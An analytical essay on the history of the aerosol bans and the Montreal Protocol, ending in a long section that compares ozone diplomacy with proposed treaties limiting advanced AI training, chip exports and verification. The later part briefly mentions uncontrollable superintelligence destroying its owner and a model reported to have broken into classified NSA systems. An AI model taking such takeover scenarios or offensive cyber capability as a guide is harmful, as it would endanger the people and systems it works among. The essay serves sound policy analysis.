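The grace period also had a drawback for exporters. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, while the Chinese companies that had switched to CFC-free models exported more. No party yet had to refuse Chinese refrigerators, so exports probably fell because foreign buyers no longer wanted CFCs. The loss helped persuade China to bring its phaseout of CFCs and halons forward by five years, to 2005. By 1995, 46 of the 60 developing countries with approved national plans had promised to finish their phaseouts before the 2010 deadline.

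### What the statistical studies found

Economists have tried to settle the question with data on which countries ratified the Protocol and when. They disagree.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, treats the Protocol as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join. Ratifications should come faster than if governments decided separately when each accession makes joining more attractive to others, and slower when governments prefer to free ride on existing members. Wagner used the ratification dates to estimate which effect was stronger. According to Barrett and Dannenberg's summary of the result, early ratifications caused others, and the trade restriction was the reason.

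Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, tested whether countries influenced one another's decisions on ratifying the Protocol. They found little evidence that governments followed their largest trading partners, and concluded that most acted without regard to what other countries did. They also rejected free riding as the reason some countries had not ratified.

This is a problem for the tipping-point account, because its effect should appear among trading partners. One possible explanation is that the United States, Japan and the main European countries all joined early, and nearly every other country had at least one of them among its largest trading partners. That would leave little variation for a statistical test to detect. Wagner's use of dates also captures more than a record of who had joined.

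An earlier paper by Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, is easier to reconcile with Barrett's argument. They found that cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s were consistent with countries acting in their own interest, without cooperating. National income and two measures of public preferences explained most of the variation. This suggests that the first members mostly made cuts they were willing to make anyway. Trade pressure would have mattered for countries that joined later, which these data do not cover.

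On balance, the statistics suggest that the trade rules played a role, but do not show how large it was. The behaviour of South Korea and Taiwan is stronger evidence, because both stood to lose a lot of exports and could expect little aid.

### Were the restrictions legal under world trade rules?

GATT, the main agreement on trade in goods, requires a member to treat every other member's products the same as similar products from anywhere else. It also forbids most import and export bans. A party to the Protocol that refused CFCs from one GATT member while accepting them from another could appear to break both rules.

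GATT allows exceptions for measures needed to protect human, animal or plant life, and for measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources if a country also restricts its own production or consumption. Such measures must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail. The exemption for complying non-parties helps meet this condition because it makes a country's treatment depend on what it does about CFCs rather than whether it has signed a treaty. The decision not to ban products made with CFCs also avoided the harder legal question of whether a country may refuse a product because of how it was made.

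No court or trade panel has had to rule on the Protocol's trade restrictions. By 1997 the OECD knew of no formal dispute over them. The 24 countries still outside the Protocol had a combined population of about 120 million and no significant CFC industry, so hardly anyone was left to bring a complaint.

### Smuggling

Although the trade rules targeted countries outside the treaty, the most serious illegal trade involved its members. Industrial countries had agreed to end nearly all CFC production by the end of 1995, but their citizens still owned millions of air conditioners and refrigerators that needed refills, and black-market CFCs cost less than the alternatives.

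Smugglers could easily find CFCs. Developing countries could still make them legally, and industrial countries could make some for export to developing countries. Russia kept producing more than its limits allowed. Recycled CFCs were exempt from the limits, so smugglers could label new gas as recycled. They could also declare that a cargo was only passing through a port and then sell it there.

In 1997 the OECD cited an estimate that 20 kt of CFCs were traded illegally each year, about 3 per cent of what the United States and the European Community had used in 1986. By one account, cocaine was for a time the only contraband in Miami with a higher street value than CFCs.

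That September the parties agreed to require licences for all imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, starting in 2000 at the earliest. They also barred any country still making a chemical after its deadline from exporting used or recycled supplies of it. They rejected a proposal to ban trade with parties that failed to set up a licensing system. The OECD blamed at least part of the smuggling on the gap between the two timetables, and thought a larger Multilateral Fund would have let developing countries finish sooner.

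## Whether the aerosol bans helped or hindered a global agreement

The aerosol bans of the 1970s probably made the Montreal Protocol somewhat easier to reach, mainly because they brought together governments that kept the talks going in 1985. Rowlands notes in *International Regime Formation*, a doctoral thesis on ozone and climate politics, that the expected domino effect never came. Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted bans like the American one (Norway's took effect only in July 1981, by his account), but the large European producers did not. The Protocol came nine years after the American rule, a delay that anyone crediting the bans with the treaty has to explain.

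### What the bans contributed

The American ban showed that a country could give up a large use of CFCs cheaply. Rowlands cites an estimate that the switch to hydrocarbons saved the American economy $165 million in 1983 alone, which is within the range of savings the EPA had predicted for consumers in 1977. The US Commerce Department had warned in 1975 that a ban on fluorocarbons could cost billions of dollars and affect millions of jobs, but that forecast included refrigeration, so the aerosol ban did not refute it.

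The countries that wanted an aerosol treaty told the other delegations that this experience had shown substitutes for CFC sprays to be feasible, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (Burgess 1993), a student paper based largely on the writings of the American negotiator Richard Benedick. The Europeans were not persuaded. Although the savings were visible by 1983, the Community still offered only its existing 30 per cent cut in 1985. The experience was probably more useful in 1987, when European governments had to judge how hard it would be to halve their CFC use and could see that the cuts in sprays would cost little.

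In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) makes the best case that the early American rules helped. She argues that they pushed companies to start working on substitutes, and that the prospect of stricter rules gave American firms a reason to want the same limits on their foreign competitors.

The evidence for the first effect is good. DuPont's research in the late 1970s followed the threat of regulation. Rowlands reports that ICI spent £5 million on alternatives in the same period and patented some of the technology for HFC-134a. Producers dropped this work around 1981, when further regulation no longer seemed likely, but they did not have to start from nothing in 1986.

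The second effect fits the dates less well. DuPont fought the EPA's proposed freeze in 1980, two years after the ban, and accepted international limits only in 1986, when it expected new rules at home. The Senate bills of 1987 added to that pressure. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) records that when Senator Chafee asked Benedick at a hearing in May 1987 whether his bills had helped in the negotiations, Benedick said they had. So the threat of a new American law did more for the treaty than the 1978 ban, although the ban presumably made that threat more believable.

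In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, Oye and Maxwell (1994) offer a general reason for the difference. They argue that regulation works best when it tangibly benefits the companies it regulates. The aerosol ban took customers from DuPont and gave it nothing in return, whereas under a worldwide limit the company could expect to sell more expensive gases.

The bans' clearest contribution was diplomatic. Four of the five countries that formed the Toronto Group had banned CFC sprays, and this common policy gave the group a text to propose. The fifth, Finland, had no known ban. The group failed to get its aerosol protocol in Vienna, but Burgess reports that the United States and its allies introduced the last-minute resolution that reopened negotiations with a target date of 1987. European industry opposed the resolution, but Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands broke with the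 rest of the Community to support it. Without the resolution, governments would have had a research treaty and no date for discussing limits again.

The American ban also kept CFCs out of the air, though the amount is uncertain. American sprays released about 136 kt in 1977, and the ban cut this to perhaps 12 kt a year. If releases would otherwise have stayed at the 1977 level, the ban prevented about 124 kt a year, or nearly 1,000 kt from 1979 to 1986. The estimate from producers' sales figures is lower, because their annual aerosol sales outside the European Community fell by only about 72 kt between 1977 and 1980, which comes to under 600 kt over the same eight years. The ban therefore prevented emissions equal to somewhere between nine and sixteen months of world output at the 1986 rate, and less if Americans would have continued to give up CFC sprays without it.

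### What the bans cost

Lower emissions may have hindered the treaty, even though they helped the ozone layer. Rowlands argues that falling CFC use made the problem seem to be going away, which weakened the case in Washington for further rules. He adds that officials partly double-counted the fall in emissions, because the scientists' lower estimates of ozone loss already reflected it. The fading public interest that Maxwell and Briscoe describe weakened the case further.

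It is hard to tell how much of this loss of interest was due to the ban. The EPA, at least, did not lose interest after 1978, and by mid-1980 it was considering much broader limits on CFCs, according to a 1981 article in the magazine *Regulation*. The change of administration and the falling estimates of ozone loss did more than the ban to stop those limits. Britain and France had no ban to make them complacent, and they were even less willing to act.

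The ban also meant that the United States had already made its cheapest cuts in CFC use. When the EPA turned to refrigeration, foam and solvents, it faced industries with few substitutes and much higher costs. In the treaty talks the United States had no easy concession left to offer, and from 1983 to 1985 it supported a protocol on sprays that required nothing new of it.

That position did not last as long as critics of the bans sometimes suggest. At Oslo in 1980 the Carter administration had offered a ceiling on total CFC production, and by November 1986 the State Department was again proposing limits on all uses. In between, the Reagan administration probably supported a protocol only because the ban already existed, since a treaty that required new American rules would have had little chance in 1983.

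American producers did lose a large part of world CFC sales after the ban, but the complaint that it handed the market to Europe is only half right. The European Community's share grew because American output shrank, while the Community's own output was 1 per cent lower in 1984 than in 1976. CFCs were expensive to ship, so European companies were never likely to take over many of DuPont's customers in the United States, and the customers DuPont had lost were mostly buying hydrocarbons instead.

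British and French suspicion of American commercial motives came from an earlier quarrel over Concorde, their supersonic airliner. The United States had granted it only limited landing rights, partly on environmental grounds. Rowlands reports that officials in London and Paris saw the campaign against CFCs as another attempt to damage the project, and he quotes a description of their anger at American "environmental neocolonialism".

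They also had economic reasons to resist from the start. In 1976 aerosols accounted for 73 per cent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 sold in the Community, compared with 48 per cent in the United States. Britain exported £70 million worth of CFCs in 1975, the year the minister Denis Howell warned that an aerosol ban could cause "a considerable loss to our balance of payments". That was almost three years before the American agencies issued their rule, so the rule can't have created British opposition.

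Companies faced the same difference in cost. Rowlands, citing a *New Scientist* report of July 1975, writes that S.C. Johnson gave up CFCs in its American sprays but not in its British ones. CFCs propelled under 5 per cent of its American aerosols and 20 per cent of its British ones. The company's history describes the decision as worldwide, so the British change may have come later.

The suspicion was mutual. Benedick told a Senate committee in his testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), that European industry mainly wanted to preserve its market dominance and put off the cost of switching. He recalled seeing an official Community negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, the French CFC producer.

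### The penalty for cutting early

The Protocol measured every country's cuts from its 1986 level, so a country that had already given up CFC sprays got no credit for it. Suppose that countries A and B each used 100 kt of CFCs in 1974, half of it in sprays, and that A bans CFC sprays in 1978 but B does not. Suppose also that other uses stay constant, and that ending a kilotonne of annual use costs $1 million in sprays and $10 million anywhere else.

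| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Use in 1974 | 100 kt | 100 kt |
| Use in 1986 | 50 kt | 100 kt |
| Limit after a 50 per cent cut | 25 kt | 50 kt |
| Cut still to make | 25 kt | 50 kt |
| Where the cut can come from | refrigeration, foam, solvents | sprays alone |
| Cost of that cut | $250 million | $50 million |
| Total fall since 1974 | 75% | 50% |

A pays five times as much as B for half the reduction. If A had waited, it would have had the same limit and costs as B. Because it acted in 1978, it spent $50 million on sprays and then another $250 million under the treaty.

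A 1974 baseline would have rewarded A, but with a 50 per cent cut it would also have weakened the treaty, because each country could have used 50 kt, for a total of 100 kt instead of 75. Keeping the total at 75 kt would have required a 62.5 per cent cut, costing A $125 million and B $175 million. The combined cost is $300 million under either baseline, so the dispute is only about how to split it.

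The real figures are similar to the example. Halving American use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 from its 1985 level would have left it 72 per cent below American output in 1974. Halving the Community's domestic sales from their 1984 level would have left them 55 per cent below its 1976 sales. The years don't match exactly and other gases also counted, but the United States clearly had to make larger cuts from its starting point, and those cuts were harder to make.

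Other countries could fairly reply to this complaint that the United States was still the largest consumer. The treaty gave no credit for early cuts, but this penalty did not prevent agreement. It does, however, give governments in later negotiations a reason to delay their cheapest cuts until bargaining starts.

A government or company might raise output to get a higher baseline. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) tests for signs of this. Using annual data from 1958 to 1987, the paper models American producers and those in the rest of the world as two players, each setting its output partly in response to the other's. Before 1975, an extra tonne of American output went with an extra 1.06 tonnes elsewhere. This rose to 1.69 tonnes for 1975 to 1982 and 1.78 for 1983 to 1987. Over the same periods, the American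 response to an extra tonne of foreign output fell from 0.84 tonnes to 0.61 and then to 0.58. The paper concludes that producers outside the United States were preparing for a treaty, and that strategic behaviour added about 200 kt to world output.

The numbers don't support that conclusion very well. Nearly all the change came between 1975 and 1982, mostly before treaty talks began. The later rise from 1.69 to 1.78 is well within the estimates' statistical uncertainty. The 200 kt figure measures the change from the period before 1975, so it includes the earlier shift, which the paper attributes mainly to the American aerosol ban. Thirty annual observations, with all foreign producers treated as a single player, can't separate preparation for a treaty from ordinary growth in demand.

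### Murdoch and Sandler's study of voluntary cuts

Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, cast doubt on an assumption both sides of this debate share, that the treaty needed help. As in their earlier paper, they asked whether the cuts countries made before the Protocol's limits took effect were simply what suited each government given what the others were doing, which economists call Nash behaviour. If so, cuts should rise roughly in proportion to national income, after adjusting for differences in public preferences.

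The data showed that relationship, and removing possible outliers made it more exact. Countries with more political and civil freedom made larger cuts. Latitude, which affects how much ozone loss threatens a country, had a weaker effect. On this reading, the first Protocol largely formalized cuts its members were willing to make anyway, and the earlier bans were voluntary cuts of the same kind.

The theory also gives some support to the view that the bans hindered a treaty. When one country cuts its emissions, the risk to every country falls a little, which gives the others less reason to cut theirs. Rowlands describes something similar in Washington after 1978, although there the United States' own cuts made further ones seem less urgent.

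The main objection concerns the data. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, showed that most of the emission figures were estimated rather than collected from the countries. The estimates overstated the cuts compared with what governments reported to UNEP, and the estimation method seemed to create a spurious link between income and cuts. When he repeated the analysis with UNEP's figures, the relationship did not hold.

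Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time could respond only to the information they had, which was the data set in the original study. They also suspected that stockpiles had distorted UNEP's figures, since large producers probably built up stocks of CFCs before converting their plants. Both points are reasonable, but the central problem remains that the estimates can't show that real cuts rose with income if the estimation method itself produces that pattern.

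Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (2002) compares the emissions implied by the Protocol with those expected if countries had not cooperated, and finds that the treaty had a real effect. DeSombre agrees. She cites Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations, who raises the possibility that countries which met their targets early found them easy or would have met them without a treaty. But she argues that industry would never have changed its processes so thoroughly without international rules.

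Even if Murdoch and Sandler are right about the late 1980s, their result doesn't settle what role the bans played. Governments may have been willing to cut CFCs because they had learned from the American experience with sprays that doing so was cheap.

### If no country had banned CFC sprays before 1985

Much of the history would have been the same without the bans. American consumers had already cut CFC use in sprays by about 40 per cent before the federal ban, and Dutch companies had mostly switched to hydrocarbons without being required to. The ozone hole would still have appeared. Benedick dates its rapid growth from 1979, the year the American ban took full effect. Congress had already passed the Clean Air Act amendments on which the NRDC later based its lawsuit.

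The usual explanations of the treaty also treat the bans as minor. Benedick told the Senate that science was "the indispensable element", and although he praised the 1977 amendments for allowing action without proof, he did not list the aerosol ban among his lessons. Haas credits a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who changed the positions of the United States and DuPont and so the conditions under which other governments and firms had to decide. That network would have existed without an aerosol ban. Peter Morrisette, writing in Resources, comes closer to giving the bans a role, because he sees the Protocol as the product of 17 years of decisions, each building on the last.

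Without the aerosol ban, the United States government would still have had cheap cuts to offer in 1987, which would have made it easier to persuade Reagan's cabinet to accept a 50 per cent reduction. But DuPont would have had a healthier CFC business to defend, and it might have resisted controls for longer.

The bans probably had their largest effect on the timing of the agreement. Without them, the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway would have had no common proposal in 1984, and perhaps no reason to work together. Someone else might have proposed the resolution that set the 1987 target, but the Community's majority did not want to, and Benedick insists that the Protocol was "by no means inevitable". A treaty would still have been likely after March 1988, when the Ozone Trends Panel reported a loss of ozone over the northern hemisphere. The bans may therefore have brought the agreement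 forward by a year or two, but this is a guess, and it assumes that the public alarm of the 1970s would have been just as strong without producing any laws.

Better evidence could settle some of the argument. Output figures for individual plants, which Auffhammer and colleagues could not get, would show whether companies raised production to gain a higher baseline. British, French and Commission files from 1986 and 1987 could show whether officials used the American experience with sprays when they estimated the cost of a 50 per cent cut. A count of newspaper stories in the United States and Britain before and after 1978 would test whether the ban made Americans lose interest, because if it did, British coverage should not have fallen in the same way. No archive can show whether the Reagan administration would have supported a protocol in 1983 if the United States had not already banned sprays.

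## How far the case carries over to limits on AI

Several proposals for a treaty on advanced AI cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent, usually without mentioning the aerosol bans that came before it. Such a treaty would probably first need a few governments willing to limit AI at home before the others agree, and the aerosol bans are the closest match for that step. Some of the comparison is sound. For example, advanced computer chips would give a group of governments more leverage over outsiders than CFCs did. The comparison is weakest for the first domestic limits, because no use of AI is both as easy to give up as CFC hair spray and as closely tied to the danger.

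### Who cites the ozone treaty

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international laboratory for the most advanced AI. Its member governments would forbid anyone else to train a model above a set limit on computation, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They did not examine whether this was politically feasible, but they suggested a route in which the United States and a few other countries would each impose a moratorium, and these "could serve as the foundation for an international treaty".

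That is roughly how the aerosol bans were supposed to lead to a treaty, but the proposal cites only the later phase-out of CFCs. It describes the phase-out as a response to the ozone hole and a switch to HFCs, but the American ban came seven years before the hole was discovered, and HFCs and similar gases replaced CFCs in only about 15 per cent of their former uses. The introduction to *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode on the lessons for AI, goes further and says that all 198 UN member nations came to Montreal to sign, though only 24 countries and the European Commission signed in 1987. Such accounts make a treaty look like the natural result of an alarming discovery.

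The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects human extinction if anyone soon builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a full treaty led by the United States and China. Countries outside it would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. The commentary bases this trade ban on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and on Cold War export controls. It mentions the Montreal Protocol only as a case in which Congress changed American law to carry out a treaty. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher called the Protocol an interesting precedent, but only to show that such rules are not unheard of.

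*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares how countries can leave treaties. No country has ever withdrawn from the Vienna Convention or the Montreal Protocol, whereas North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the United States has twice given notice of withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. Finke also borrows the two-stage approach of the ozone talks. Governments agreed on research in 1985 and left limits for later, but Finke would impose limits at once and settle the conditions for relaxing them later.

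| Agreement or proposal | What it limits | What can continue | Outsiders | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | production and consumption of CFCs and halons | any use within the limits | bans on trade in the chemicals and some products | possible after four years |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | large training runs outside the joint laboratory | narrow AI | no AI chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment | not specified |
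| Scher and colleagues | large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | existing models, narrow AI, small training runs | no AI chips or chipmaking equipment | 12 months' notice, giving up large groups of chips |
| Finke | computation used in training | other AI development | pressure to join | four months' notice, after extraordinary events |

Others use the case more loosely. Baxter, in *The Architecture of the Threshold*, compares computing power to CFCs, as the physical ingredient that a treaty could cap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites CFCs only as an example of harm to bystanders, and compares that harm with the emissions from data centres.

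Critics think the precedent makes an AI treaty look easier to achieve than it would be. One commenter on a forum post by Dlal celebrating the Protocol's anniversary called ozone an "exceptionally easy problem", with few factories and simple substitutes. Another replied that AI is also concentrated, in a handful of leading laboratories in one country. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, attribute the Protocol's success to scientific consensus, available alternatives and fair economic terms, and expect AI to be harder because it moves faster and competition is fiercer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead cites the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as the strongest precedents for binding rules with inspections.

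The ozone problem looked much harder before the treaty than it does now. Governments failed to agree on any limits in 1985, and in 1986 DuPont still needed about five years to produce substitutes in volume. However, the critics are right that spray cans were an easy case, and the early bans covered little else.

### Is there a use as dispensable as sprays?

Most people hardly missed CFC sprays, and a tonne of CFC-12 from a deodorant did as much damage to the ozone layer as a tonne from a hospital refrigerator. The United States could therefore eliminate nearly half of its CFC consumption by banning the least valuable use.

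Banning AI's many trivial uses would do little about the danger that these treaties address. That danger comes from training ever more capable general models, and a single model may write jokes, contracts and computer viruses. A ban on apps that make fake nude pictures, for example, could spare many people serious harm, but developers would keep training larger models at much the same pace because they don't train them for such apps.

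The best candidate for a substitute is narrow AI, systems built for one kind of task. Hausenloy and colleagues would not restrict tools for medical imaging and fraud detection, and they expect the joint laboratory's first results to resemble AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scher and colleagues would also let people keep using existing general models. A cap on training would therefore disrupt consumers less than the aerosol bans did, because nobody would have to give up a product they already use.

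Limits on general AI models would mean giving up whatever better ones might have offered. The comparison with sprays fails here, because hydrocarbons did the same job as CFCs for less money. A narrow AI tool does one job, and someone has to know in advance that the job needs doing. Much of the value of a general model is that it can take on tasks for which nobody has built a tool. Narrow AI could replace part of that value, but nobody has shown how much.

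A government would also struggle to decide what counts as essential. The FDA could ask whether a cytology spray would work with a pump bottle, but nobody can reliably tell what a new general model will be able to do before a company trains it, which is why the proposals limit computation instead. The draft treaty lets its technical body allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, and such exceptions can grow. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*, an essay about climate policy, describes how American farmers delayed the phase-out of methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone. They obtained exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption", and a great deal of AI could qualify on the same grounds.

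### Would progress continue elsewhere?

When the United States gave up CFC sprays, the gas it saved stayed out of the air whatever other countries did. A national pause in AI, by contrast, would mostly delay AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

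These estimates may be too low, because companies that are behind learn from the leaders' published work and might slow down without it. But the incentives are worse than they were for CFCs. A pause by the leading AI developer would give its rivals a reason to speed up, while the American aerosol ban gave foam makers abroad little extra reason to use CFCs.

A treaty might also penalize the country that paused first, as the Protocol's 1986 baseline penalized the United States. The draft agreement would let countries keep running models trained before it took effect. Every developer would therefore have a reason to finish its largest model before the deadline, and a country that had already paused would enter the treaty with weaker models than its rivals.

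A limit on computation can also leak through better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous value each year. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations but leaves those below 10²² unmonitored, so a model needs a hundredfold gain in efficiency to drop from the first level to the second. At the estimated rate, that takes:

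ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

A run of 10²² operations takes about a week on 16 H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip, and the draft lets people own that many without monitoring. Growth in foams, refrigeration and other uses of CFCs took about ten years to offset the fall in CFC spray sales. Better training methods could undo a much tighter restriction in less than half that time.

To prevent this, the draft also bans research that would make general models more capable or cheaper to train, a restriction it describes as unwelcome but necessary. The Montreal Protocol needed no such ban. It limited a short list of gases and left chemists free to look for others.

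A training cap would also leave companies with chips they could use to run more copies of their existing models, much as the aerosol ban left CFC plants with gas to sell to foam makers. Scher and colleagues accepted this because, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously seem to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that if someone had already trained a model that could largely automate AI research, a treaty would need much more invasive controls on how people use the model. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a cap on training alone now looks less adequate.

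### Could a leading developer profit from limits?

DuPont accepted limits on CFCs when it expected regulation anyway, wanted its European rivals to face the same rules, and hoped to sell more expensive substitutes. Its wish for rivals to face the same rules has a clear parallel in AI. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would favour slower development, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A company that would like to slow down, but not alone, has a reason to support common rules.

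A freeze might also suit whichever company had the best model when the freeze began. Nobody could legally train a better one, and the company would no longer have to pay for ever larger training runs. The European capacity cap offered CFC makers similar protection. But by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's limit, and anyone could download many of them. Competition from these free models would hold down the price of all but the very best.

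Safer AI designs could resemble DuPont's substitutes, which could not compete while CFCs remained legal. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that safer designs lose out at present because the extra safety reduces performance, and that a moratorium would give them a chance. They compare this with unleaded petrol, which improved once governments restricted leaded petrol.

DuPont, however, knew which compounds it would sell in place of CFCs. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they have little evidence for safer architectures, and Finke notes that many developers treat provably safe AI as unattainable. A company with a working design of this kind would gain a great deal from a rule requiring it, but until one exists, developers have no new product to sell under limits.

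They also have more to lose. Scher compares a CFC market of roughly $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. The first figure is presumably a year's sales, while the second reflects all the future profits investors expect, so the ratio of 400 is misleading. Scher roughly estimates that the AI industry is about 30 times larger than the CFC industry.

The share of each company's business at stake may matter more than the size of the industry. CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* makes the same point about oil companies, which would have little left without fossil fuels. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like the oil companies in this respect, while Google, which has other large businesses, is closer to DuPont.

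The threat of domestic rules, which did much to change DuPont's position, was still weak for AI in mid-2026. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had set up reviews of new models before release, but made them voluntary. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers had called for binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban, but most of the leading developers are outside both countries.

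### Do chips give the leverage that CFC trade gave?

An author's comment under *What AI governance can learn from climate* recommends copying the Protocol's trade measures, because a country could leave the Paris Agreement without penalty. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* explains that such measures are hard to apply to climate because almost everything people trade involves fossil fuels, so there is no narrow class of goods to restrict.

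AI has such a class of goods in advanced chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. CFCs were much easier to make, and South Korea, China and India could probably have supplied themselves. A country that lost access to advanced chips would find them much harder to replace.

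The draft agreement also rewards countries for joining. Members could buy chips freely as long as the chips were tracked, and keep using them under supervision. The Protocol similarly lifted its trade restrictions for countries that met the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the treaty's rules without joining, as it did with the Protocol, but this time the other countries would depend on it for chips.

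But a chip embargo would put different pressures on the members' own companies. The Protocol's first trade measure was a ban on imports, which protected CFC makers inside the treaty from cheap competition. An embargo on AI chips is a ban on exports, so Nvidia would lose customers and would probably oppose it. This should make the threat less credible, but the United States has shown that it will bear some of the cost. By 2025 it had already restricted exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to dozens of countries.

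Those controls also show the limits of chips as leverage. The United States did not offer to lift them for countries that agreed to stop short of superintelligence, so they gave nobody a reason to accept a limit on AI. They also gave China a reason to build its own supply chain, which Scher and colleagues say already produces some notable AI chips, so an embargo may become less useful for bargaining the longer it lasts.

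Smuggling would be tempting as well. Scher and colleagues put the price of a single H100 at about $31,000 in 2025, and the chip is much easier to hide than CFCs of the same value. A country outside the treaty could also rent chips in a member country over the internet. The draft would allow this if it were monitored, though members could forbid it.

### Checking that countries comply

Large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as a home, so a site with 100,000 of them needs as much as a city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Scher estimates that about three factories in the world make the main processors, so inspectors could track new chips by monitoring everything that leaves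 those factories. That would be fewer plants than inspectors would have had to watch for CFCs.

Establishing what the chips are doing is harder, because inspectors would have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. One proposal is to slow the connections between groups of chips, since training requires them to exchange far more data than running a model does. Another is to repeat a small part of the declared work and compare the results. Scher describes this research as early-stage and says that verifying a research ban is one of the plan's weak points. The leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, so interviews and whistleblowers would be useful, but a few people with ordinary computers could still work on a new method.

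Ozone negotiators could also check companies' production figures against the amount of CFCs in the air. In the mid-2010s the levels of some banned chemicals began to rise again, and countries had largely brought the problem under control by 2020. No instrument can similarly measure how much AI training takes place worldwide.

The consequences of cheating differ too. A secret CFC plant slightly delays the recovery of the ozone layer, but one successful violation of the AI agreement would defeat its purpose if its assumptions about superintelligence are right. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five security agreements and found verification essential. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections, failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme. An AI treaty would need checks closer to the on-site inspections used for nuclear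 weapons than to the Protocol's national reports.

### Military value and rivalry with China

The American rule of 1978 exempted some military sprays, but no country expected CFCs to give it a decisive military advantage. Countries may expect one from AI. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Miotti, who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, quotes the head of the National Security Agency as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours.

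Scher argues that superintelligence has no military value, because a system that nobody can control would destroy its owner along with everyone else. If governments believed this, they would have a stronger common interest in stopping than they had over ozone. But models that fall short of superintelligence are very useful to armies and spy agencies. Nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, so governments would have to give up some of these useful models to be sure of avoiding superintelligence. According to Scher and colleagues, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to do so as of mid-2025.

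In the 1970s the United States asked its allies to give up CFC sprays as it was doing. Its AI policy in 2026 has so far been different. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the government used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic had to disable both for a time. This national limit on AI was meant to keep a powerful technology from foreigners, so it gave other governments no example to follow.

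Any treaty would also need terms that both the United States and China could accept. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change* notes that American politicians turned against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, because it did not require China to cut emissions. The Montreal Protocol gave China ten extra years to comply and later gave it money, but at the time China used only a small fraction of the world's CFCs. China is now second in AI, so giving it a ten-year delay would make an AI treaty pointless.

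China's position on AI limits may not be fixed. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that many climate campaigners long regarded China as a wrecker, yet it now installs more renewable power than the rest of the world combined. The essay sees a similar assumption about China in debates about AI. The example is encouraging, but China profits from selling solar panels, and restraint in AI would offer it no comparable export industry.

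### Speed and scientific agreement

Thirteen years passed between the Molina–Rowland paper and the Montreal Protocol, nine of them after the American rule. If training efficiency kept tripling every year for nine years, the computation needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of nearly 20,000. That pace may not last, but Miotti thinks superintelligence could require so few resources within a few years that monitoring would become impossible. This is the best argument for Finke's plan to put limits in place before governments agree on the details.

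Under Finke's plan, the treaty would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. Finke says the Vienna Convention set no limits because it was uncertain which measures were appropriate. Another reason was that both sides had proposed limits and each preferred those it had already adopted.

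AI negotiators could reach the same kind of deadlock over relaxing the limits, and a government that wanted the limits to end would only have to wait. The Protocol's default was safer, because its 50 per cent cut would go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it. An AI treaty could likewise keep its limits until a large majority voted to relax them, though this would make some governments less willing to join.

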